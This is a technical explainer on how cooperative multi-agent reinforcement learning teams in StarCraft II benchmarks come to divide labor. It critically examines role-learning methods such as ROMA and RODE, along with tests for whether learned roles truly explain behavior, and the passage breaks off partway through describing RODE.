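# Roles and Intentions as Explanations of the Division of Labor in Learned Agent Teams

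## What it means to explain a team by roles and intentions

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several artificial agents together, by trial and error, to increase a reward. An agent is a program that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions, and the reward is a number that rises when things go well. Researchers apply the method to robot swarms, autonomous cars and units in computer games. The agents often come to do different parts of a job although nobody assigned the parts, and observers describe them as they would a human team, saying that one agent has a certain role or that another intends something. These words may refer to something that drives the agents' behavior or may be labels that the observer adds, and watching for longer does not settle which.

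In one battle in the strategy game StarCraft II, a team of ten units faces a larger army. The team has one Medivac, which heals, and two Marauders and seven Marines, which shoot. The army has one Medivac, three Marauders and eight Marines. A separate learning agent controls each unit on the team. Suppose the team wins after long training, and a spectator notices the Medivac hovering behind the Marines and healing whoever is losing health. The spectator can explain this in two ways. "It is the healer" gives the Medivac a role, a pattern of behavior that is tied to one part of the team's task and that different agents can take up. "It is trying to protect the wounded" gives it an intention, a goal or plan that the spectator believes the agent is committed to.

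The two explanations lead to different expectations. If the Medivac's role is healer, it should keep healing, and another agent in its place should do much the same. If its intention is to protect the wounded, it should adapt to the situation, flying around an obstacle to reach a hurt Marine and doing something else when nobody is hurt.

In this team, calling the Medivac "the healer" explains almost nothing. The game gives Medivacs a heal action where other units have an attack action, so the label would fit even if the Medivac chose its actions at random. A claim that one of the seven identical Marines serves as a decoy would be more interesting, because only training could have given it that role.

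### How such a team learns

Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, published this battle as one of 14 in the SMAC benchmark. Researchers call each battle a map, and most map names are short codes for the armies. On 2s3z, two Stalkers and three Zealots fight an equal force; on 10m_vs_11m, ten Marines fight eleven. The ten-unit battle above is MMM2, named for its three unit types that begin with M. A few names describe the terrain or tactic instead, such as corridor, where six Zealots must hold a narrow passage against 24 Zerglings. The game's hand-written rules control the enemy. Researchers sort the maps into easy, hard and super hard, and MMM2 is super hard.

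All agents on a team get the same reward. In SMAC's default setting, it rises with the damage the team deals and the enemies it kills, with a bonus for victory. Healing adds to the reward only indirectly, by keeping Marines alive to shoot. So if the Medivac ends up "protecting the wounded", that is not a goal its designers wrote into the reward.

Each agent also observes only what lies within a fixed distance of its unit, called the sight range. Its shooting range is shorter. An agent cannot distinguish a teammate outside its sight range from a dead one. During a battle, it can base its decisions only on its trajectory, the sequence of its observations and actions.

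Training is less strict. Because it takes place in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use the positions of all units, the Medivac's remaining energy and everyone's last actions, none of which it needs once the agents play for real. This arrangement is called centralized training with decentralized execution. Usually, one neural network also serves every agent, so what one Marine learns is available to all. The agents can still behave differently, because the network receives different observations for each of them and programmers commonly add the agent's number to its input. Any division of labor therefore comes from a single network responding to different inputs, not from a separate "healer network".

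Several role-learning methods build on *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018). In QMIX, each agent's network scores every action open to that agent, estimating how useful the action is given the agent's trajectory so far. A second network, the mixer, combines the scores of the chosen actions into one estimate of the reward the whole team will collect. Training compares this estimate with the reward the team receives and passes the correction back through the mixer to adjust the individual scores.

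The mixer obeys one restriction: its weights cannot be negative. Raising one agent's score can therefore never lower the team estimate. Mathematicians call such a combination monotonic, and write the condition as

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_a} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } a,$$

where $Q_a$ is the agent's score and $Q_{tot}$ the team estimate. Say the Medivac scores healing at 5 and waiting at 2, a Marine scores shooting at 7 and retreating at 4, and the mixer currently adds half the Medivac's score to twice the Marine's. Healing with shooting comes to 16.5, and the other three combinations come to 15, 10.5 and 9. Each agent can pick its own top action without knowing the other's choice, and together they land on the combination with the highest team estimate. This is why the agents can do without the mixer after training.

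The restriction can keep agents from finding the best joint action. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) gives a small game in which two robots earn 12 if both choose the first action, lose 12 if only one does, and get 0 if neither does. The first action is the best or the worst choice depending on what the partner does at that moment. No single score can express this, so QMIX may learn to avoid the action and earn 0. Some divisions of labor pose the same problem, as when two identical Marines must decide at the same instant which of them will draw fire. Agents can get around this if something fixed, such as their numbers or starting positions, already tells them apart.

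### Roles inside the agents and roles that an observer assigns

QMIX has no component that represents a role. If a QMIX team divides its work, any description of roles comes from people who watch the recordings afterwards. Other methods build a role into the network, which computes it from what the agent observes and then uses it to help determine the action. In *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020), the role is a point in a continuous space. A vector that a method assigns to an agent in this way is called a role embedding.

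A role that an observer assigns to an agent requires no such variable. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) finds clusters of behavior after training, using only recorded trajectories. This kind of analysis is post hoc and does not change the agents.

A researcher can overwrite a role inside an agent, for example by giving a Medivac a Marine's role, and see what happens. This is not possible with a cluster that an observer found in the data. However, a role inside the agent may not matter, because training may produce a network whose actions hardly depend on it, and a cluster may track something that does drive behavior. Teams of language models add a case between the two. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), collective rewards train one shared model to distribute copies of itself over roles such as building, leading and verification. The role is part of how the system works,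 but a copy with the title of verifier does not necessarily verify anything.

Methods that build roles in often use mutual information to make those roles affect behavior. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a team's members behave in two equally common ways and their roles always match their behavior, the role carries one bit about the behavior; if the roles are random, it carries none. Training that rewards high mutual information between role and trajectory pushes agents towards roles that someone could guess from their behavior.

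A role can have high mutual information with behavior and still be uninteresting. The type of a randomly chosen unit among the ten in MMM2 is uncertain by about 1.16 bits, and a role that merely repeats the type would contain all of that information. Since Medivacs heal and Marines shoot, the role would also be quite informative about behavior. A more useful measure is how much information about behavior the role adds once the unit type is known, which is zero for a role that repeats the type.

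Accounts of intention divide along a similar line. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the view that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system has goals. As *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarizes it, one can only describe how well a model with beliefs and desires fits the system's behavior. On this view, "it is trying to protect the wounded" is a good explanation if it predicts well, and there is no further question of whether the system really has that goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) instead defines intention within causal models, through the reasons for which an agent chooses its decision, and argues that one can infer such intentions from behavior. Roughly, if the wounded are a Medivac's reason for flying forward, it should no longer fly forward when they are safe anyway. Prediction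 alone cannot distinguish such a Medivac from one that flies forward at second eight of every battle, but changing the battle so that the wounded are safe can.

### Four tests

Four tests make it possible to compare explanations by role or intention across very different systems.

*Agreement across runs.* A training run is one complete training from one random starting point, its seed. This test checks whether separate runs, or separate analyses of the same recordings, produce the same roles or goals. If they don't, the roles are accidents of one run or analysis and don't show what the task or method tends to produce. The roles could still be real within that run, because a team may divide its work sharply in every run but in a different way each time. In 50 runs of a simple navigation task, for example, Omidshafiei and colleagues found runs with similar rewards but different behavior.

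To explain a team to people, roles or goals have to correspond to categories that people can name and recognize. Otherwise they may predict behavior very well and still explain nothing to the person who wanted an explanation. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that agents that learn a cooperative game by playing with copies of themselves can arrive at conventions that people find hard to understand. A good way to check for a match is to count how many correct predictions people make using the explanations, since almost any cluster will suggest some name to somebody. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) did this with maps of a search-and-rescue mission for four agents. Each participant answered prediction questions once with the new explanations, which showed how the agents' tasks depend on one another, and once with a baseline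 that described agents singly. Participants did better with the new explanations and also rated them higher, but the correct answers are the stronger evidence.

Researchers can test an explanation by roles or intentions by changing or removing an agent's role, or its intention signal (the message in which it announces its plan), and checking whether behavior changes as predicted. If nothing changes, the role or signal accompanies the behavior without producing it. The prediction must be specific, because any unfamiliar input may disturb a network. For example, a Medivac given a Marine's role should behave more like a Marine, not just perform worse.

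A role or goal has to predict more than unit type, position or time step already does. A role that fails this test only renames something anyone could see in the battle's setup.

SMAC makes this last test hard to pass. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only their own number and the time step. Such an agent cannot see the enemy and can only replay a memorized schedule. Blind teams trained with MAPPO, a common learning algorithm, matched normal teams on several maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z, and blind teams trained with QMIX also did well on MMM2. The blind approach failed completely on only four maps. It works on the others because each map starts with the same units in the same places and then unfolds in nearly the same way.

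A blind Medivac does not observe health, so it cannot choose its patients based on who is hurt. A spectator who watched it win would quite possibly still say that it was protecting the wounded. This makes it hard to infer intentions from SMAC videos, though it does not prove that agents that can see the battle also memorize a schedule. Ellis and colleagues also tested trained QMIX agents by hiding all information about the units and trying to recover the agents' team value estimates. Typical errors were 5 to 10 percent of the average estimate for most of a battle. The agents may still rely on what they see, since a small difference in the estimate can decide whom to heal. SMACv2, the new benchmark from Ellis and colleagues, draws the units and starting positions at random for every battle, so a fixed schedule no longer works there.

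### Measuring agreement with the adjusted Rand index

Saying that two runs produced the same roles requires a measure of how well their groupings agree. Suppose that run A sorts six agents into the groups {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and run B sorts them into {1,2,4} and {3,5,6}. The raw Rand index is the fraction of pairs on which the runs agree, meaning that both put the pair together or both keep it apart. Six agents form 15 pairs. Both runs put 1 with 2 and 5 with 6, and both keep five pairs apart (1 and 5, 1 and 6, 2 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 4). That makes 7 agreements out of 15, or 0.47, which looks like partial agreement.

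Random groups of the same sizes would do slightly better. The formula in *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) puts the Rand index to expect by chance at 0.52 for this case. The adjusted Rand index removes the share that chance explains. In the form that *Optimal Variable Clustering for High-Dimensional Matrix Valued Data* (2021) gives, it is

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{M - E}.$$

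$S$ is the number of pairs that both runs put in the same group, here 2. $E$ is the number expected by chance. Each run groups 6 of the 15 pairs, so $E = 6 \times 6 / 15 = 2.4$. $M$ is the average number of pairs grouped by each run, here 6. The result is $(2 - 2.4)/(6 - 2.4)$, about −0.11. A value of 1 means identical groups, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less than that, so runs A and B agree no better than chance.

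The index is also very coarse with so few agents. There are only ten ways to split six agents into two groups of three. One matches run A's split and scores 1, and the other nine all score −0.11. Two unrelated runs would therefore match perfectly one time in ten, so a single matching pair of runs is weak evidence of stable roles.

Agent numbering can also make the score misleading. If agents 3 and 4 swap names in run B, its groups become those of run A. If the six are identical Marines with interchangeable starting places, the two runs may have found the same division of labor with different agents in the parts, in which case the low score reflects only who does what. It is safer to have both runs, or both analyses, sort the same set of recorded trajectories. *Preliminary analysis of Sus scrofa movement using Hidden Markov Models and Networks* (2025) gives an example of a good score on common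 data. It fitted a model of behavioral states to the movements of wild boar 20 times from different seeds, and the median adjusted index between fits was above 0.75 for most animals. Only the analysis changed between those fits, and such agreement is harder to reach when the agents are also retrained each time.

The index does not depend on the names of the groups, nor should it, because "role 2" in one run may be "role 1" in the next. Comparing labels would then show disagreement even where the roles are the same. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) compared three seeds of a controller for a four-legged robot, where a hidden code selects how the robot does its task. In some comparisons, no code led to the same behavior under both seeds, although the behaviors themselves were stable.

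Cross-play does not use groups. Researchers take agents from separate runs, put them on one team and look at the score. A drop shows that the runs settled on incompatible ways of working together, which may or may not involve different roles. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) found that cross-play between seeds was a fair substitute for cross-play between different implementations of a method. It also found that the number of seeds matters, since three odd seeds could have distorted the averages if there had been fewer seeds in total. Every seed usually plays with every other, so a bad one spoils many pairings.

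## ROMA: roles learned as points in a continuous space

As far as its designers knew, ROMA was the first attempt to learn roles through deep reinforcement learning. In earlier role-based systems, programmers decided which roles a team needed and what each one involved. That approach suits a software project better than a battle that changes every second, so Wang and colleagues wanted training to produce the roles. They point to Adam Smith's pin factory, where making one pin can take eighteen tasks. A single network shared by all the workers would have to represent every skill, while separate networks would force workers with the same job to learn it independently. ROMA compromises by giving agents with similar roles similar networks, so what one of them learns also helps the others.

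### From observation to role to action

ROMA keeps QMIX's action scores and its mixer, and adds a new part inside the agent. At every time step, a small network called the role encoder receives the agent's current observation and outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve, in three dimensions. The program then samples a point from that distribution, and this point is the agent's role:

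$$(\mu_i, \sigma_i) = f(o_i), \qquad \rho_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_i, \sigma_i)$$

Here $o_i$ is the observation of agent $i$, $f$ is the encoder and $\rho_i$ is the role. A role is three numbers, for example (0.2, −1.1, 0.7). The role is sampled, so the numbers vary a little even when the observation stays the same.

A second network, the role decoder, converts the three numbers into weights for the agent's network, which makes the decoder a hypernetwork (a network that outputs another network's weights). The agent's network has three layers. The first processes the observation, the second is a memory of 64 values that carries over from step to step, and the third turns the memory into a score for each action. The decoder supplies the weights of the third layer only. On MMM2, an agent has 18 possible actions, so this layer has 64 × 18 = 1,152 weights, and the role's three numbers determine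 all of them.

In a toy version, each agent has one memory value and its role is a single number, $\rho$. Suppose the decoder has learned to output the weight $1 + \rho$ for advancing and $1 - \rho$ for retreating, and an action's score is its weight times the memory value. Two Marines have the same memory value, 2, but different roles. The Marine with role 0.5 scores advancing at 3 and retreating at 1, so it advances. The Marine with role −0.5 scores advancing at 1 and retreating at 3, so it retreats.

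The observation can therefore influence an action both through the memory, as in QMIX, and through the role. If wounded Marines learn to retreat, either route could be responsible, and a plot of the roles doesn't show which.

### The losses that shape the roles

Nothing in this design obliges the three numbers to resemble a role. The encoder could output the same point for every agent, or points that jump about at random. Wang and colleagues therefore add two terms to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

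$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{TD} + \lambda_I \mathcal{L}_I + \lambda_D \mathcal{L}_D$$

The first term is the standard QMIX loss. It subtracts the team estimate before a step from the sum of the step's reward and the discounted estimate afterwards, then squares the result. If the estimate was 11, the reward is 2, the next estimate is 10 and the discount is 0.99, the difference is 2 + 9.9 − 11 = 0.9 and the loss is 0.81. The other two terms concern the roles. After a search, the researchers fixed their weights, $\lambda_I$ and $\lambda_D$, at 0.0001 and 0.01 for all experiments.

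#### Identifiability

A role computed from the current observation might change at every step, which would make learning unstable. Wang and colleagues want roles that one could identify from an agent's behavior over a longer time. Their formal goal is high mutual information between the role and the agent's past trajectory, given the current observation. Since they cannot compute this directly, they train a third network, the trajectory encoder, to estimate the role from the agent's history, and penalize the gap between its estimate and the role encoder's output:

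$$\mathcal{L}_I = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{KL}\big( p(\rho \mid o) \,\|\, q(\rho \mid \tau, o) \big) \right]$$

In this formula, $p$ is the distribution from the role encoder, $q$ is the one from the trajectory encoder, and $\tau$ is the trajectory up to the previous step. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is 0 when they are identical. For two one-dimensional Gaussians with the same variance, it equals the squared distance between the means divided by twice the variance. If the role encoder outputs a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for a Marine, and the trajectory encoder outputs one with mean 0.5 and variance 1, the divergence is 0.25 / 2 = 0.125 nats, or about 0.18 bits. If both variances were 0.1, the smallest ROMA allows, the divergence would be 1.25 nats, so the same shift in the role is penalized more when the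 encoder's output is less spread out.

The role encoder receives only the current observation, so the role is independent of the past once that observation is known. Wang and colleagues state this independence in their appendix and use it to simplify the formula for their objective. It also means that the mutual information they set out to raise is exactly zero, whatever the encoder learns.

The loss can still help keep roles stable. In the implementation, the trajectory encoder works from the agent's memory, so the loss is low when the role follows smoothly from what came before. But a low loss doesn't guarantee that a role contains information about behavior. If the role encoder output N(0, 1) for every agent at every step, and the trajectory encoder always predicted N(0, 1), the loss would be 0 even though the roles would carry no information.

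#### Specialization

The second loss concerns pairs of agents. Either two agents should have similar roles, or they should behave differently. Wang and colleagues train a further network, the dissimilarity model $d$, which takes two trajectories and outputs how different they are. For every pair they require

$$I(\rho_i; \tau_j \mid o_j) + d(\tau_i, \tau_j) > U$$

where $I$ is the information that agent $j$'s trajectory gives about agent $i$'s role. They scale both terms to lie between 0 and 1 and set $U$ to 1. A pair can meet the requirement with similar roles, with different behavior, or with some of each. To stop the dissimilarity model from simply declaring every pair different, they also minimize the overall size of the matrix $D$ that contains all the dissimilarities. The loss that they use in practice, with the trajectory encoder supplying an estimate in place of $I$, is roughly

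$$\mathcal{L}_D = \|D\|_F - \sum_{i \neq j} \min\{ I_{ij} + d_{ij},\; U \}$$

where $\|D\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Take a team of one Medivac and two Marines. Each pair counts in both directions, which makes six terms in the sum. Suppose that the Marines' trajectories reveal each other's roles completely (information 1) and the Medivac's role has nothing to do with either of them (information 0). The loss then depends on which pairs the dissimilarity model marks as different:

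| Pairs marked as different | Size of $D$ | Sum over pairs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| The Medivac and each Marine | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| All pairs | 2.45 | 6 | −3.55 |

Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the dissimilarity model towards the second row, which most people would also choose. Marking the Marines as different would enlarge $D$ without any benefit, because the cap $U$ already applies to them.

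Now suppose that all three agents had the same role and that any trajectory revealed it. The sum would be 6 with no dissimilarity, and the loss would fall to −6, so this formula on its own does not favor a division of labor. The scaling works against such a collapse because it always turns the lowest information value into 0, so the pairs cannot all score 1. The first term of the total loss also works against it, since it rises when a Medivac acts like a Marine and loses battles. A similar collapse happened in *MARC*, a course report by the Stanford students Kolawole, Kaura and Mudigonda. They tried a role loss from another method that was supposed to keep agents apart, and the role vectors of all agents ended up pointing in almost the same direction.

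With these example numbers, the total loss is 0.81 + 0.0001 × 0.125 − 0.01 × 4, or about 0.77. The role terms are much smaller than the first term, but only they train the trajectory encoder and the dissimilarity model, and the ablations below show that they matter a great deal.

### What the trained teams did

The best-known result comes from a single battle on 10m_vs_11m, in which ten identical Marines face eleven. Wang and colleagues plotted the mean of each Marine's role distribution at several time steps. At the first step, the roles grouped by position, and the Marines quickly formed an arc from which many of them could shoot at the enemy's front line. At step 8, the roles grouped by remaining health. The healthiest Marines, whose roles lay far from the rest, moved forward to draw fire while the others stepped back and shot from a distance. By step 19, the roles reflected both health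 and position, and two Marines with similar positions had roles close to each other. The roles of dead Marines formed a separate group, which grew as the battle went on.

Other maps gave similar results. On one, six Stalkers and four Zealots face 30 Zerglings and 10 Banelings, which explode on contact. The team learned to send two Zealots forward one after the other, so that the Banelings exploded on them instead of on the rest of the team. At that moment, the first Zealot's role was quite different from all the others. On a map with Zerglings and Banelings on both sides, four Zerglings hid until the explosions were over, and their roles also formed a cluster.

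On MMM2, the researchers instead tracked how roles changed during training, comparing the first step of the battle at three stages. At the start of training, the roles were random. After six million training steps, the Medivac's role had moved away from the others and the team began to win. Between six and ten million steps, the roles of Marines and Marauders separated as well, and the win rate rose further. After training, the average dissimilarity between trajectories was 0.9556 for agents of different unit types and 0.0780 for agents of the same type.

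ROMA did substantially better than QMIX and four other algorithms on six SMAC maps and three new ones, with five seeds for each. Its lead was larger on maps with more agents. In the notes to their code, Wang and colleagues explain that they ran all the algorithms on an old version of SMAC, which gives different scores from the latest version. The comparison between the algorithms is still fair, but these win rates can't be reliably compared with those from other work.

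### Whether a role restates the observation

A role in ROMA is a function of the observation plus random noise. Anyone with a Marine's full observation and the encoder could calculate the mean of its role, so the role cannot contain anything about the battle that the observation lacks. The role could still be useful as an explanation because it reduces a SMAC observation, a long list of numbers about the agent, its teammates and its enemies, to three numbers. An observer could use those three numbers to learn which facts matter at a given moment.

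That is the most generous reading of the 10m_vs_11m battle, and it fits some moments better than others. At the first time step, all ten Marines have full health and the same unit type. They differ only in position and its consequences, such as which teammates they can see, so any grouping of their roles had to reflect position. Step 8 is more informative because the Marines by then differ in both health and position, and their roles grouped by health when they could have kept grouping by position.

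Even so, "the healthiest Marines go forward" describes the behavior at step 8 as well as any role does, using only the Marines' health. A role passes the test of gain over a simple description only if it predicts a Marine's next action better than health, position, unit type and time step do together. Wang and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

MMM2 is a harder case for ROMA because its battles always start alike, so an agent's first observation is practically the same each time. The roles that separated during training were roles at that first step. They can show only that the encoder learned to distinguish agents by type and starting position, which the map determines before anyone moves. On their conference slides, Wang and colleagues summarize the finding as "Different unit types have different roles". Roles of this kind, such as the Medivac as healer, are among the least interesting.

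*ExRole* (2026), a study of learned roles in teams of language models that answer questions, gives an example of a proper control. It tested whether a role might merely rename an agent's number or its turn to speak. With the trained models held fixed, the researchers shuffled the speaking order and the assignment of agents to roles independently of each other. They also found that adding the role to a predictor of behavior that already had the agent and the phase of the task raised its macro-F1, a score between 0 and 1, by about 0.24 to 0.68. Researchers could run the same test on ROMA, with unit type, health and position in place of agent and phase.

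A role that adds no information may still improve play, because how a network receives information can matter as much as the information itself. Hong (2026), in *Learned Coordination Conventions in Cooperative MARL*, trained teams of one Marine, one Marauder and one Medivac on SMACv2. Adding unit-type labels to the input of a plain network raised the win rate from 46.4 to 48.0 percent, well within the noise between seeds. A different network received the same labels through attention, a mechanism that weights each teammate's data according to the agent's own, and won 79.4 percent. Perhaps a third of that gap may come from how the plain network handles empty input slots, but most of it seems to come from the attention network's design. ROMA's role also gives the observation a new route into the network, so a higher win rate doesn't show that the role gives agents new information.

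### Whether dissimilarity can confirm the roles

Wang and colleagues present the gap between 0.9556 and 0.0780 as empirical evidence, and suggest that a threshold on dissimilarity could decide when a behavior counts as a role. But the dissimilarity model is part of the specialization loss, which trains it to output high values where one agent's role gives little information about another's trajectory and low values elsewhere. Training therefore pushes the model to agree with the roles, and this favors a large gap. An independent check would need a measure of behavior that was not used in training, such as how often each agent attacks, heals or retreats.

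The dissimilarity scores are also relative. If they were scaled as the researchers describe for training, the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, however small the original difference was. An average of 0.96 then means that pairs of different types lie near the top of the range, not that they behave in almost entirely different ways. It is also unsurprising that a network can separate the types, since the recorded actions alone are enough to tell them apart.

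The lower figure, 0.0780, mostly describes the seven Marines. MMM2 has 45 pairs of agents, 22 of which share a unit type, and 21 of those 22 are pairs of Marines. The low average suggests that the Marines behaved much alike compared with agents of different types. If one of them had served as a decoy for most of a battle, a good dissimilarity model should have set it apart, though an occasional decoy could still disappear in the average. On this map, then, the published figures support a division of labor between unit types but give no sign of one among identical units. The evidence for a division among identical units comes from the battle on 10m_vs_11m and the hiding Zerglings, which Wang and colleagues describe without publishing dissimilarities.

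The researchers also chose the names for those roles, by watching the battles and writing down what each cluster seemed to do. People recognize "protecting the injured" as a category, so ROMA easily meets the test of matching human categories. The match would mean more if people who had seen only the role plots could predict what a Marine would do next.

The plots show the mean of each role distribution, but the decoder receives a point sampled from it. The variance is at least 0.1, so samples typically fall about 0.3 or more from the mean in each dimension. Clusters that look separate in the plots can therefore overlap in the samples the decoder receives if their means are close enough.

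### Changing a role after training

One could test the effect of roles under intervention on 10m_vs_11m by giving a badly wounded Marine the role of the healthiest one at step 8. If the role drives the behavior, the wounded Marine should move forward and draw fire. If it still steps back, the memory route probably controls retreating, and the role cluster is only correlated with it. Wang and colleagues do not report such an experiment.

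Experiments on a related system suggest that the answer is hard to guess. Kolawole and colleagues gave each agent a learned vector, computed from its own history, and swapped these vectors between agents after training. In one task, the agents had to spread out over several landmarks and could see each other. Their vectors formed clearly separate clusters, yet swapping them lowered the team's score by only 0.17, from about −32. The other task was a riddle in which agents enter a room one at a time, see only a light bulb, and must announce when everyone has visited. One agent has to act as the counter, but the agents can't tell which one from what they see. Swapping vectors in this task lowered the score from about 0.7 to zero or less.

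Kolawole and colleagues conclude that a role vector matters when the role is hidden from the current observation, and that separate clusters alone don't show that the agents use them. This is student work with three seeds per result, so it deserves some caution, though the difference between hidden and visible roles is large. ROMA's roles are visible, because its encoder computes them from the current observation alone, which the agent also sees. But ROMA's role sets every weight of the final layer, so swapping roles could well disturb the play without producing the behavior that the new role predicts.

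### Whether another run would give the same roles

Wang and colleagues used five seeds to measure win rates, but they show the development of roles on MMM2 for only one of the learning curves. They do not compare roles between seeds, so whether separate runs learn similar roles remains an open question.

On MMM2, the roles would probably agree across runs, at least at the start of a battle, but only because the map sets the unit types. A comparison on 10m_vs_11m would be more informative, because it would show whether the healthiest Marines move forward in every run or whether some teams learn to win in a way that doesn't depend on health.

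The three axes of ROMA's role space have no fixed meaning, so a role in the upper corner in one run may correspond to one at the bottom in the next, and the coordinates cannot be compared directly. One solution is to feed the same recorded observations to the encoders of two runs, cluster the roles from each, and use the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the two clusterings agree. The result then also depends on the clustering method and the number of clusters. RODE, a later method, avoids having to cluster the roles by defining them as groups of actions.

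Results from a few seeds can mislead in this area, and a single learning curve is even weaker evidence. Hong measured which teammate each unit type gave the most weight to. With three seeds, the Marine seemed to favor the Marauder. With five seeds, it favored the Medivac in four, as theory had predicted, and Hong withdrew the earlier finding as an artifact of the small sample.

Anyone replicating ROMA would also have to specify which results they expect to recur. In *EVOCHAMBER* (2026), a pool of agents specialized while working through a stream of hard math problems. Across three runs, the average degree of specialization stayed between 0.114 and 0.131, but a different agent became the leading specialist each time. ROMA could show the same pattern on 10m_vs_11m, forming a front line in every run but with different Marines in it.

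### Whether the roles are indispensable

Wang and colleagues conclude from MMM2 that gradually specialized roles are "indispensable in team performance improvement". They cite the timing, since the Medivac's role separated as the team began to win, and the results of ablations, which test versions of ROMA with parts removed.

The timing is consistent with the claim, but causation could also run the other way. A team that discovers healing starts to win, and because the same training signal shapes the role encoder, the Medivac's role may drift away from the others as a by-product. Three snapshots from one training run are not enough to separate cause from effect.

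The ablations are better evidence. With both role losses removed, ROMA won no battles on MMM2. When Wang and colleagues tried each loss separately, on MMM2 and two other maps, the specialization loss contributed more to the win rate. The identifiability loss alone raised it only slightly, but made training steadier, for instance on 10m_vs_11m. One would roughly expect this from the formulas, since only the specialization loss compares agents with each other.

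A version of QMIX with extra layers, about as large as ROMA, did worse, so size doesn't explain ROMA's lead. A version in which each agent had its own network learned more slowly than ordinary QMIX, so letting agents differ isn't enough to explain it either.

But without its two losses, ROMA also did worse than plain QMIX on two of the three maps. The encoder and decoder apparently made learning harder there, and part of the losses' effect is to offset this. The ablations show that ROMA's role components need the role losses, but not that a team needs roles or that the losses help because the roles become specialized. The losses might instead help mainly by keeping the weights of the final layer from changing erratically.

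One could separate these explanations by keeping the decoder and replacing the learned role with the agent's unit type, health and position. If that version won as often, the benefit would come from letting these facts determine the final layer, and the learned roles would be unnecessary. Wang and colleagues did not include this test in their ablations. Better-tuned QMIX, which has no role variable, later won the same maps, so roles can be "indispensable" at most to ROMA's own design.

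## RODE: roles learned as groups of actions

ROMA computes a role from what an agent observes, and the role can influence every action in ways that are hard to trace. Later that year, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020) introduced a more restrictive method in *RODE*, where an agent's role limits which actions it can take for the next few steps. Two of the researchers had also worked on ROMA.

Wang and colleagues argue that learning roles from scratch may be no easier than learning without them, because training still has to search the combined actions of the whole team. On corridor, where six Zealots face 24 Zerglings, each Zealot has 30 actions: one attack per enemy, four moves, stopping and doing nothing. The team has 30⁶, or 729 million, combinations at every step. With QMIX's mixer, the agents don't have to compare these one by one, but training still has to try enough of them to find the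 good ones. In their football example, a player without the ball on the attacking team only needs to explore moving and sprinting. If each Zealot had two actions to consider, the team would have 64 combinations.

### A sub-task and a policy

RODE defines a role as a pair, a sub-task $g_j$ and a policy $\pi_{\rho_j}$. The policy gives a probability to each action the role allows, depending on the agent's trajectory. The sub-task is

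$$g_j = \langle I_j, S, A_j, P, R, \Omega_j, O, \gamma \rangle$$

where $I_j$ is the set of agents that currently have the role, $\Omega_j$ the observations they receive and $A_j$ the actions they may take. The remaining symbols come unchanged from the full task: its states, the rules by which they change, the reward, the function that produces observations, and the discount. Each agent has exactly one role at a time. The action groups may overlap, and together they must cover every action.

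Every sub-task has the same reward $R$, whether its role contains only attacks on Stalkers or only retreats. The definition therefore specifies who has a role and which actions they can use, but not what the role is for. The later method *LDSA* (2022) defines a sub-task with a policy over the full set of actions, so two sub-tasks can use the same actions for different purposes. RODE would tend to merge such sub-tasks. For example, attacking to distract the enemy and attacking to kill involve the same actions, so they would probably end up as one role.

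### How training forms the groups

Training starts with a fixed number of roles that all contain every action, so at first they make no difference. Meanwhile, a network called the action encoder learns a vector of 20 numbers for each action. The encoder is part of a forward model, which predicts what happens next. Given an agent's observation, the vector of its action and the actions of its teammates, the model predicts the agent's next observation and the team's reward. Its loss is

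$$\mathcal{L}_e = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sum_i \| p_o(z_{a_i}, o_i, a_{-i}) - o'_i \|^2 + \lambda_e \sum_i \big( p_r(z_{a_i}, o_i, a_{-i}) - r \big)^2 \Big]$$

Here $z_{a_i}$ is the vector of agent $i$'s action, $a_{-i}$ the actions of the other agents, $o'_i$ the actual next observation and $r$ the actual reward. The networks $p_o$ and $p_r$ predict $o'_i$ and $r$, and $\lambda_e$ is 10 on all maps.

Suppose a Zealot's observation has only two entries, the distance and health of the nearest enemy. The model predicts 0.5 and 0.4 with a reward of 1.5, and the true values are 0.6 and 0.2 with a reward of 2. The observation error is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The squared reward error has a weight of 10, so it adds 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, which is nearly all of the loss. Two actions with similar consequences can have similar vectors without making the predictions much less accurate, but an attack and a retreat need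 different vectors.

After 50,000 steps, the k-means algorithm sorts the action vectors into groups. It places $k$ centers among the points, assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its points and repeats. Each group becomes the action set of one role. Outliers join every group so no role ends up with a single action. The groups then stay fixed for the rest of training, which usually lasts two million steps.

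RODE fixes its groups of actions before the team has worked out a division of labor, so the groups capture how the game responds to actions and cannot reflect such a division. RODE explores by replacing some of the agents' choices with random ones, and on most maps the random share falls from 100 to 5 percent over the first 50,000 steps. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z the decline takes 500,000 steps, so the agents there still choose at random about 90 percent of the time when the groups become final.

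### How an agent gets its role

Every $c$ steps, usually five, a role selector gives each agent a role. All agents share this network, and each applies it to its own trajectory. The selector turns the trajectory into a vector $z_{\tau_i}$ and compares it with a vector for each role, which is the average of the role's action vectors:

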